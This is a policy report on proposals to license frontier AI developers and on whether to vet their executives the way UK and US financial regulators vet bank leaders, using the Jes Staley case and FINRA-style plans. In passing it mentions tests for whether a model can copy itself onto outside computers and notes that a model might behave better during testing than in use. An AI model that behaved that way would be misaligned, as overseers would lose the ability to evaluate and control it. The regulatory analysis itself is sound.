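# Proposals to license frontier AI developers and vet their leadership

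## How financial regulators license firms and vet the people who run them

Proposals to license frontier AI developers would require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems to get official permission before training or releasing them. Scholars, US senators and some of these companies have put forward versions since 2023. Some versions are modelled on financial regulation, including plans for an AI counterpart of the industry body that polices American stockbrokers. Financial regulators license firms, and in Britain and many other countries they also decide who may run them, so a bank's shareholders cannot appoint a chief executive whom the regulator considers dishonest or incompetent. An AI scheme could license developers without vetting their leaders.

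Under licensing, the law forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. Ordinarily, a company may do whatever no rule forbids, and courts deal with any harm afterwards. The authority can also withdraw its permission, and that threat gives officials leverage over the business for as long as it operates.

An activity licence covers a single act. A drug company needs approval for each new medicine, and an AI developer under a similar scheme would apply each time it wanted to release a model. An entity licence covers a company's right to operate at all. UK banks need entity licences because the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars anyone from taking deposits or carrying on other regulated business without authorisation. Regulators examine a bank's capital, systems and management before granting it. They have much more reason to examine a chief executive when deciding whether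 a company may operate than when deciding whether one model is safe to release.

### The UK test

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) monitors how British financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, monitors whether banks and insurers are financially sound. Both apply the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which started with banks in 2016. The regime followed a parliamentary report on the banking industry after the financial crisis. Hickman (2022) notes in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* that every witness agreed bank culture had to change.

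Section 60A of the Act requires a firm to satisfy itself that a candidate is fit and proper before it applies for their approval, as Saunders' *Will I pass the Fit and Proper test?* explains. The firm must consider the candidate's qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics. It then sends the regulator an application and a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the candidate will be responsible for. The regulator has three months to approve the application, with or without conditions or a time limit, or refuse it. The candidate can challenge an unfavourable decision at a tribunal.

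The regulators' judgement turns on three criteria, which appear in the FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, part of its Handbook of rules and guidance:

- honesty, integrity and reputation
- competence and capability
- financial soundness

Officials use judgement in applying these criteria to the particular job and firm. A past breach of the rules does not automatically make someone unfit. The FCA considers whether it involved dishonesty, whether the person knew they were breaking a rule, how long ago it happened, whether it was part of a pattern, and whether they have shown remorse. The same lapse may be worse in someone senior. Dishonesty outside work is always relevant, and even small-scale fraud is likely to be enough for a finding of unfitness. Lawful opinions on social media do not count against someone merely because colleagues find them upsetting. Firms need not monitor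 their staff's private lives, and need to look into them only where they have good reason.

After approving a senior manager, the regulator can still act against them personally if the firm breaks a rule in an area they run and they failed to take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The regulator has to prove the failure; Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove their innocence. The statement of responsibilities matters here because without one each executive can blame another. The penalties include public censure, a fine, withdrawal of approval and, under section 56 of the Act, an order that bans the person from some or all roles in the industry.

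Below the senior managers, firms themselves certify each year that staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs, and most other employees have to follow basic conduct rules.

UK regulators are now working out how these duties apply when a bank uses AI, and who is accountable for it. Licensing proposals for frontier developers raise the separate question of who may lead a company that builds AI systems.

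### The American counterparts

The United States spreads similar powers across several agencies and relies less on prior approval of top executives. The closest equivalent to a personal licence is registration with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. Brokers and the principals who manage them must register, pass examinations and disclose their criminal and disciplinary history. Someone with a felony conviction in the past ten years needs special permission to work at a FINRA member firm.

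Under section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, federal banking agencies can remove a bank executive and bar them from the whole industry. The agency must show misconduct (such as a legal violation or an unsafe practice), an effect (such as a loss to the bank or a gain to the executive), and culpability (personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety). The requirement to notify regulators before appointing directors and senior executives applies mainly to banks already in trouble.

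If a person has committed securities fraud and the conduct shows them to be unfit, the SEC can also seek to bar them from serving as an officer or director of any public company, including companies outside finance. The bar requires a securities violation, so reckless engineering alone would not trigger it.

### Five ways to reach an individual

These rules differ in when they touch a person and in what they can do to them. A regulatory scheme can reach the people in charge in five ways, and it can use several at once:

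1. Not at all. The duties and the fines fall on the company.
2. A named person must sign or answer for compliance, as with the UK statement of responsibilities.
3. Punishment after a breach. The person pays a fine or receives a public censure, and may keep the job.
4. Disqualification after a breach. A UK prohibition order, a US bank removal order and an SEC bar all work this way.
5. Approval before appointment. The person cannot take the post until a regulator agrees.

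The second through fifth items all apply to the chief executive of a British bank. Only prior approval lets a regulator keep out someone who has not yet broken any rule. It is also the most intrusive, because every candidate has to go through it, including the great majority who would never have caused trouble. It also depends on what the regulator can find out beforehand, which may be little.

### Jes Staley at Barclays

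Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015, a few months before the SM&CR began. He had passed the fit and proper test and received the prior approval that the previous regime already required for the job.

The FCA and PRA first penalised him in May 2018, fining him £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous whistleblowing letter. They found that he had fallen short on skill and care, but did not find that he lacked integrity, and they let him keep his job.

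The case that ended Staley's career concerned his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about the relationship. Barclays replied in a letter that October that Staley did not have a close relationship with Epstein and that their last contact had been "well before" he joined the bank. Outer Temple's *Staley v FCA* recounts that Staley was accused of approving the letter recklessly and without integrity. Emails between the two men contradicted the letter. Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA summary quoted in Global Relay's *FCA work in review* (2025). According to the FCA's decision notice, the two were in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment.

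Staley left Barclays in November 2021. In October 2023 the FCA published its decision to ban him and fine him about £1.8 million, which he challenged in the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears such cases. The tribunal dismissed his challenge on 26 June 2025. It found that both statements were inaccurate, that he knew this, and that he acted recklessly in approving them, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* (2025). Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) lists the three rules he broke, which required him to act with integrity, to be open and cooperative with regulators, and, as a senior manager, to disclose what the regulator would reasonably expect to know. Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025) explains that the ban covers any senior management or significant influence function at any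 regulated firm. The tribunal cut the fine to about £1.1 million after leaving unvested shares out of the calculation, a reduction also reported in LexisNexis' *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA prohibition of former Barclays CEO Staley* (2025).

The test worked in a sense, but Staley was banned for misleading his own regulator in the letter, almost four years after he got the job. No check at appointment could have caught that. The friendship already existed in 2015, and it did not stop his approval. The case leaves open whether the regulators would have refused him had they known more. They would have had trouble finding out from Barclays, since the emails came from his earlier career at JPMorgan.

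The tribunal ruled more than five and a half years after the letter, when he had been out of the bank for more than three. LexisNexis describes prohibition orders as protective measures, not punishments, but by then the order could protect only against his return. The continuing duty of candour did give the FCA a clear offence to pursue, and the FCA did not have to prove that the friendship had harmed Barclays or its customers.

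### The record, and the cuts of 2026

It is hard to say how many unsuitable people the approval process keeps out. The headline figures published with the FCA's April announcement of reforms (FCA, 2026) measure how quickly applications were decided, not how many candidates failed. The FCA decided 99.7% of its applications within the three-month limit, and the PRA decided all of its own.

The number of refusals is also a poor measure of how many candidates vetting screens out. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the finance ministry's response to a consultation, explains that regulators rarely attach conditions or time limits to an approval, partly because the formal notices involved carry a stigma. A refusal involves formal notices too, so a firm that expects one has good reason to withdraw its application first. FCA guidance also allows officials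 to discuss a candidate informally with the firm while the application is pending, so some screening happens without a refusal. Counting withdrawals would overstate the screening, because some candidates withdraw simply because they took another job.

Enforcement moves slowly. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee a supplier before a botched computer migration locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. This fairly small fine came five years after the migration, and the PRA did not ban him. The bank itself had paid £48.65 million in fines. A similar case could arise at a technology company if an executive had to answer for a system that went live before it was ready.

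According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for its routine supervision of firms and acknowledges that enforcement cases take a long time to bring. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) was favourable. Regulation Tomorrow's piece of the same title (2020) reports that the evaluation found senior people were taking more responsibility for their actions and were easier for firms and the PRA to hold to account. About 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* pointed out that the survey covered only 120 firms, less than a tenth of those the PRA regulates. A bigger worry is that the respondents were regulated firms telling their own regulator whether its rules worked.

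None of this measures deterrence. An executive who reconsiders before approving a misleading letter leaves no record, and few bans could mean either that the regime frightened everyone into good behaviour or that nobody enforced it. There is also no good comparison group, because the rules took effect for all British banks together, after years of changes to capital requirements and pay rules. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a complaint several firms made to the Treasury that the accountability rules put off international candidates, particularly Americans. If they are right, personal liability does affect people's choices. But the complaint does not show whether it drives away reckless people or merely cautious ones, and it comes from firms with an interest in lighter rules.

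Those firms are getting much of what they asked for. The Treasury and both regulators have set out to halve the regime's burden, and one change already took effect on 24 April 2026. Firms could previously let someone cover an unexpected vacancy for up to 12 weeks without approval. Now they have 12 weeks just to submit the application, and the candidate can stay in the post until the regulator decides (HFW, 2026). The regulator has three months to decide, so a person could hold a senior post for nearly six months before anyone outside the firm has ruled on their fitness. The conduct rules do apply to them during that time.

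Regulators put the larger changes out for consultation on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the regulators would abolish formal certification for that group, and that the FCA expects firms' yearly compliance costs to fall by £229.9 million, or about 53%. For some senior posts, firms would do their own vetting and notify the regulator of the appointment instead of waiting for approval. Of the five ways, these posts would lose only prior approval, so the managers would still answer personally for their areas.

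The Treasury reports broad support for that shift, but a minority feared that firms would make unsuitable appointments under internal pressure, such as from a parent company's headquarters, and that the process would lose the regulator's objectivity. The Treasury plans to let regulators require prior approval at particular firms for posts that normally need only notification. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* have given a similar warning. The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer preventive tools, which raises the risk. It is relying on firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability to compensate. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes depend on a bill that, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), had passed the Lords and was before the Commons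 in late November.

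## The 2023 proposals: "Frontier AI Regulation" and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI systems. Senator Lindsey Graham had compared AI with nuclear reactors, which nobody can build without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham also wanted the licensing agency to be able to take the licence away, since a company that could lose its whole business would have a strong reason to behave.

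Senator John Kennedy then asked the witnesses for specific rules. Altman gave him three:

- a new agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw the licence
- safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release (for example, whether it can copy itself onto outside computers)
- audits by independent experts

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency, and Altman said he loved his current job. None of Altman's three points included a condition on who could run a licensed company.

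Altman suggested that the easiest way to decide who needs a licence would be to measure the computing power used in training, but he preferred a test based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, individual researchers and open-source projects would be exempt. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need licensing, and that he was thinking of systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area.

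The other two witnesses proposed different schemes. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medicines. A developer would have to argue that a model's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would check the argument. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence.

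### From penalties to licences

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 researchers, set out how licensing might work. It covered general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The researchers judged that the models then in use did not yet seem to have such capabilities, but that the next generation might. Some worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that might have needed the licences. The paper includes a note that not every author endorses every claim.

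"Frontier AI Regulation" presents compliance measures from mild to strict, starting with voluntary certification, which it describes as probably not enough for frontier models. Next come mandatory safety standards, enforced by an authority that could publish the names of offenders, fine them and, in extreme cases, shut a company out of the market. The paper's example of an extreme case is a company that ignores a regulator's explicit instructions and keeps releasing models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage. To catch such conduct, the authority might need powers to demand information, inspect sites and require audits.

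"Frontier AI Regulation" also considers requiring a licence to deploy a model widely, because penalties come only after a breach. To get the licence, a developer would have to show before release that it had met the safety standards. The paper's suggested standards include testing for dangerous capabilities, checking how reliably people can control the model, and letting outside experts examine it. The developer would then have to match the terms of release to the risks it had found, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. The paper compares the licence requirement to the rule that a drug company may sell a medicine only after proper testing.

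A deployment licence might come too late, because a model can be stolen or leaked before its release. Companies also use new models internally and test them with paid workers first, so a model can affect the world well before its official launch. Some models may never be launched, if the developer uses them to create other products and sells those instead. For these reasons, "Frontier AI Regulation" suggests that a licence to develop frontier models could be a useful addition. Such a licence might require strong security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper acknowledges that approval at the development stage is less common in other industries, but there are precedents, such as the special certificate that experimental aircraft in the United States need before they can fly.

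"Frontier AI Regulation" would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It says that applying licensing to the systems of 2023 could have been excessive. It also says that the rules should not weigh too heavily on new entrants, and that the government could subsidise smaller companies' compliance costs. The regulator would need its own AI experts, because companies can more easily influence officials who depend on them to understand the technology.

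"Frontier AI Regulation" adds in a footnote that at either stage "one could license either the activity or the entity". It does not develop the distinction, although only an entity licence would give a regulator much reason to look at a company's leaders.

### Where the paper reaches individuals

"Frontier AI Regulation" mentions sanctions on individuals mostly as examples from finance. It cites the SEC's power to bar people from serving as directors or officers of public companies as a case where a regulator can exclude someone from an activity that needs no licence. A footnote adds that insider trading and securities fraud can lead to criminal sentences. Both sanctions are imposed after misconduct, and the paper does not develop an AI version of either.

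The comparison closest to advance vetting is with the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. Most people who possess, use or transfer these materials must register with the government, and security risk assessments are meant to keep out "possible bad actors". An AI counterpart might run background checks on engineers who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which would help prevent theft. But a chief executive who never handles the weights might not need clearance, and a security check would not show whether someone was likely to release an unsafe model under commercial pressure.

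The paper also cites EU bank licensing to show that financial regulators can revoke permission to operate. Its footnote refers to the Capital Requirements Directive (*Directive 2013/36/EU*, 2013), which requires banks to get authorisation before they start business (Article 8) and lets the authorities withdraw it (Article 18).

The footnote omits Article 13, which requires the authorities to refuse a licence if the members of a bank's management body fail the test in Article 91. Under that test, as the European Union amended it in 2019, members must be "of sufficiently good repute" and have enough knowledge, skills and experience for their duties. The authorities can remove members who fall short. They can also withdraw a licence when a bank no longer meets the conditions for having one, so a bank could in principle lose its business because its management body is unfit.

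"Frontier AI Regulation" does not discuss this condition in its section on licensing. Its sample requirements for a development licence concern security, record-keeping and risk assessment, and a company could meet all of them under a dishonest chief executive. The paper gives no reason for leaving management out. The omission is not necessarily a rejection, since the paper was surveying options and cited the bank licence only to show that a regulator can revoke one.

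The EU has since made its test for bankers more detailed. The European Parliament's *Amendments to the Capital Requirements Directive* (2024) require banks to assess most new members of the management body before they take up their posts, and the authorities then verify the result. Member states had to write these rules into national law by 10 January 2026. Under ESMA and EBA's draft *Joint ESMA EBA guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2026), the authorities must assess every member, and at large institutions they should also assess the chief financial officer and the heads of internal control. By contrast, Britain plans to replace prior approval with notification for some senior posts.

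### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced an outline for a US AI law. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that had heard testimony from Altman, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The outline, published by Blumenthal's office, begins with a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body.

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have required companies to register if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. It went further than Altman's proposal and "Frontier AI Regulation", both of which would have exempted the systems of 2023, including GPT-4.

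A licence would depend on the developer maintaining four programmes:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance
- reporting of adverse incidents

The outline does not define any of the four. It also sets no standard that a model must meet in testing, so a company might qualify by running a testing programme even if the results were poor. Developers would have to register information about their models, but the oversight body would audit "companies seeking licenses", which suggests a licence for the company more than a separate one for each release.

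The body could enforce the rules itself, and the senators wanted Congress to consider giving state attorneys general the same power. Private individuals could sue over harms such as breaches of privacy or civil rights. The senators also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. Where existing law fell short, victims and enforcers should be able to take "companies and perpetrators" to court. "Perpetrators" could cover individuals who misuse a model, but the outline does not mention executives.

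The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would not test developers' executives for honesty or competence, and its conflict-of-interest rule almost certainly applies only to the regulator's staff. The rule says "Personnel must be subject to strong conflict of interest rules", without specifying whose personnel. But it comes at the end of the paragraph on the oversight body, straight after that body's duties, and its stated purpose is to limit "capture and revolving door concerns". A regulator is captured when it starts serving the industry it is supposed to control, and the revolving door is the movement of people between the two.

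### The senators' 2025 bill

Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. On 29 September 2025, the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

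This falls short of approval regulation because the department could not veto a release. It would test a system and report the risks, but a developer that had cooperated could still release the system after a bad result. The bill mentions licensing only as one of the subjects on which the department must advise Congress within 360 days. Even so, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because it requires information from developers and enforces this with fines, and expected it to grow into active regulation.

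The ban on release applies only when a developer gives outsiders access. A company could keep using a system internally, though it would still have to join the programme and supply information. Such internal use is one of the reasons "Frontier AI Regulation" considers a development licence.

The fines apply to any "person" who breaks the rules, a term that in American statutes usually includes companies as well as individuals. The definition of a developer covers a person who "owns" an advanced system, so an individual owner might be liable in an unusual case. But the bill gives executives no duties of their own. It doesn't require anyone to certify compliance, and it has no provision for barring people from running an AI company.

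The bill, S. 2938, went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. Parts of the bill may survive in a draft from Senator Blackburn's office, which reuses its headings on compulsory participation and the evaluation programme.

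### Can a regulator approve a model?

Marcus's comparison with the FDA soon attracted criticism. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined what makes approval regulation work for medicines. The regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. These two powers strengthen each other, and companies test more thoroughly because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers.

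Approval depends on a product that the regulator can define. A drug is the same molecule in the pharmacy as it was in the trial, but a developer or customer can change what an AI model can do by training it further or connecting it to new tools. It is unclear when the altered model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. These changes also make it harder to learn from experience, because reports about many variants of a model may not add up to useful evidence the way reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug do.

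Regulators also need to know which harms to test for. They know that many drugs strain the liver and have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. With frontier AI, they may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. Testers tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that officials' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

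They stress that none of this proves approval regulation is impossible for AI. Testing methods may improve, and regulators may be able to detect large training runs because they need so much computing power. But their account helps explain why the FDA comparison draws attention away from executives. With medicines, they write, the thing regulated is "the molecule even more than the firm".

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a much more detailed scheme, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It imagines a Federal AI Administration that would oversee any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that no model had passed when the report came out. The process has five phases:

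1. The developer discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much computing power it intends to use.
2. It applies for permission to train. The application covers the model's design, the training timetable and security measures, and it predicts what the model will be able to do at various points in training.
3. The agency monitors the training. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one.
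4. The developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the model passes, the agency sets the conditions for its release.
5. After release, the developer keeps up the required safety and security measures, and the agency can order a recall.

The scheme certifies only the model, not the applications built on it, which makes the product easier to define. The agency could also make exceptions to the threshold, for instance to include a smaller model with an unusual design. The developer's predictions partly address unknown harms, because the agency gets a warning before release if a model turns out to be far more capable than forecast. But the warning does not show which dangers to test for. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements, and designing reliable experiments to test them, among its five major challenges.

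The aviation record is also less reassuring than it looks. *Certified Safe* notes that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, but that figure excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 on a type of aircraft the FAA had certified.

Certification also relies on the developer being honest. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company might fake its test data or secretly use a model internally, and it recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. None of its seven recommendations is to vet the people responsible for the application. Bank regulators do vet such people, though Jes Staley passed their test and later approved a misleading letter to them.

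### Competition and free speech

Licensing could also protect the companies that already have licences. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, raised this objection in a 2024 essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Altman's support for licensing raises the same suspicion, since OpenAI could afford compliance costs that a new rival could not. His proposed exemption for smaller developers would help a start-up only until its models could compete at the frontier. "Frontier AI Regulation" accepts that regulation can increase the power of established companies, and says that those who design it should actively work against this.

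A threshold based on computing power makes the problem harder over time. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scored worse on a standard test than a model from late 2023 with only 7 billion. As methods improve, a fixed threshold lets increasingly capable models through without review. Lowering it brings in smaller companies, which might be unable to afford the process. The industry concentration that worries Wheeler could, however, make licensing easier to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with only a few large firms, because officials can keep track of them.

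In the United States, a licensing law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts there are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code abroad. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

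A developer that wanted to publish its model weights could rely on these cases. The government could reply that weights are a working tool and that people cannot read them to learn or exchange ideas, as they can with source code. It could also argue that preventing something like a biological attack justifies the restriction. The outcome would probably depend on what the licence covered. Security rules for training, or conditions on selling access to a model that stays on the company's servers, should be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the weights.

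## Proposals modelled on financial supervision, and the case for vetting executives

Officials who approve individual AI models must decide when a changed model counts as new, and developers change their models constantly. Regulating the company instead partly avoids this problem. Several proposals since 2025 would do this, and most are openly modelled on the regulation of banks or stockbrokers. They adopt its inspections, licences and industry-funded watchdogs, but rarely its vetting of executives.

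### Choosing companies instead of models

A law could apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer this trigger to thresholds applied to individual models. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that reasoned at length before answering and beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Yet it would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

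Officials would also have to define training, including whether to count the computing power that a developer uses to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. If a large model designs a more efficient successor, the successor might need too little computing power to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but that companies would exploit the answers to stay just under the threshold. A spending trigger could miss a newcomer that reached the frontier cheaply.

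Their proposal specifies which companies a law should cover but deliberately leaves open what those companies must do. It is therefore compatible with all five ways of reaching an individual and doesn't choose among them. However, they say the rules should often cover a developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders. Both depend on management at least as much as on any model.

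### Bank-style supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level, as bank supervisors do. They would also learn about models that a company was using internally but had not released. At first they would mostly collect reports and spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

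The approach gives officials a lot of discretion. Wills accepts that they might use it arbitrarily, and that companies would not always know how to comply. Supervisors might also be lenient with companies that could later hire them at much higher salaries, and hackers would target supervisors for their access to secrets. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that supervision should be used only where no other kind of regulation can work and the goal is important enough to justify the discretion, and that frontier AI meets both conditions.

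Wills's outline puts the duties on the developer and gives supervisors no separate power over its executives, so on the five-point scale it does not reach individuals at all. Supervisors would still learn a good deal about the executives, because someone who has read a company's internal documents for two years can judge its chief executive's honesty far better than someone who has only an application form. But a supervisor who came to distrust the chief executive could formally threaten only the company.

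### A FINRA for AI

In 2026 the debate turned to who would supervise developers. In April Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, proposed that the US government oversee a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) modelled on FINRA, which oversees brokers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts how the idea spread. Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO". Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC.

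*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes Hassabis's plan for a body that the leading developers would pay for. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for testing about 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of distributing a model in the United States. The body would also encourage companies to publish information about their models, maintain strong cybersecurity and fund safety research. These responsibilities would fall on companies rather than on individual executives.

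Under the Bessent plan, an independent regulator would vet the safety of models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The administration circulated a draft executive order internally, so it is unclear whether it gave executives any duties. Nothing reported suggests that they would have needed approval.

FINRA registers individual brokers and their managers. Proposals for an AI version keep its funding model and government overseer but, strangely, mostly omit the register of people.

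The draft order then stalled, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Six companies instead signed voluntary commitments at the end of September, and Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. The White House does not seem to have formally abandoned the FINRA plan, but it has not set up an SRO or published a timetable for one.

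### Licensed safety officers

Thomas's version is the most detailed, and it does apply to some individuals. Every company with a model trained on at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join the SRO, and the supervising agency could add companies that had plainly organised themselves to avoid the threshold. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even for purely internal use. A developer could appeal against a decision to the SRO's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

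Each developer would also designate safety officers, who would form a standing industry-wide committee that could warn the SRO's board directly of new risks. Thomas bases this on a similar committee of technical experts at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the SRO for the power grid. He suggests that officers might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on the required evaluations. The licence would make them personally accountable, and they could take it with them to another employer. The SRO would serve as their professional body, like those for actuaries and lawyers.

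This idea combines two of the five ways, because a named person answers for the evaluation and needs approval beforehand. It would also include disqualification if the SRO could withdraw the licence, though Thomas does not discuss withdrawal or what applicants would have to prove. The idea could strengthen safety staff against their own bosses, because an officer who signed a false evaluation would risk a whole career, while one who refused to sign would have a credential to show the next employer.

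The licensing requirement does not cover chief executives, who can appoint the safety officers, set their budgets and replace an awkward one with a more obliging licence holder. Thomas proposes more scrutiny for the people who run the regulator than for those who run the companies. An independent member of the SRO's board would need the support of majorities of both the industry members and the sitting independents, and the supervising agency could veto the choice.

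### Who has proposed vetting chief executives?

Explicit proposals to put the heads of AI developers through a fit and proper test appear to be very rare, if any exist. The nearest work in corporate-governance scholarship is Kruszewska's *AI for ALL*, which argues that Britain needs a special corporate framework for AI developers and would reconsider directors' duties, the composition of boards and the rules on takeovers. Kruszewska worries that existing company law favours short-term profit for shareholders. Her reforms would change what directors have to consider, but would not give a regulator a say in who they are. She also notes that there is little research on the corporate governance of AI developers.

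In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) discuss directors of companies that use AI. They argue that courts should hesitate to defer to a board that lets an algorithm make its decisions, but they do not propose new duties. They also note that the EU's AI Act does not regulate boards directly.

The British debate about senior managers and AI is also about companies that use AI, mainly banks. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a committee of MPs wants guidance by the end of 2026 on how far managers must answer for harm that a financial firm causes through AI. Regulators had earlier asked whether a senior manager should have a distinct responsibility for AI, and Corporate Compliance Insights reports that most feedback opposed the idea.

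Campaigners have also concentrated on companies. ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants a statutory regulator to license frontier developers, and the American group ARI (2026) wants federal minimum standards for their safety frameworks. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls for a named person with the power to overrule a frontier system, and a count of how often they do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI partly establishes named accountability, since signatories agree to define who is responsible for severe risks at each level of the company, including the top, but the company chooses those people itself.

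### The case for vetting

One argument for vetting is that it would take few resources. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. A regulator that assessed several executives at each would have a few dozen people to consider, while British financial regulators deal with thousands.

Those few people also make unusually consequential decisions. Officials have trouble checking the decisions afterwards, because they have no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that outside evaluators usually see only what the company allows them to see. A regulator in that position relies heavily on what the company tells it, so it has good reason to care whether the person in charge tells the truth.

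Company fines may do little to change an executive's behaviour. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has complained that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Shareholders bear most of the cost, although a founder who owns a large part of an AI company would lose more from a fine than a salaried bank executive would.

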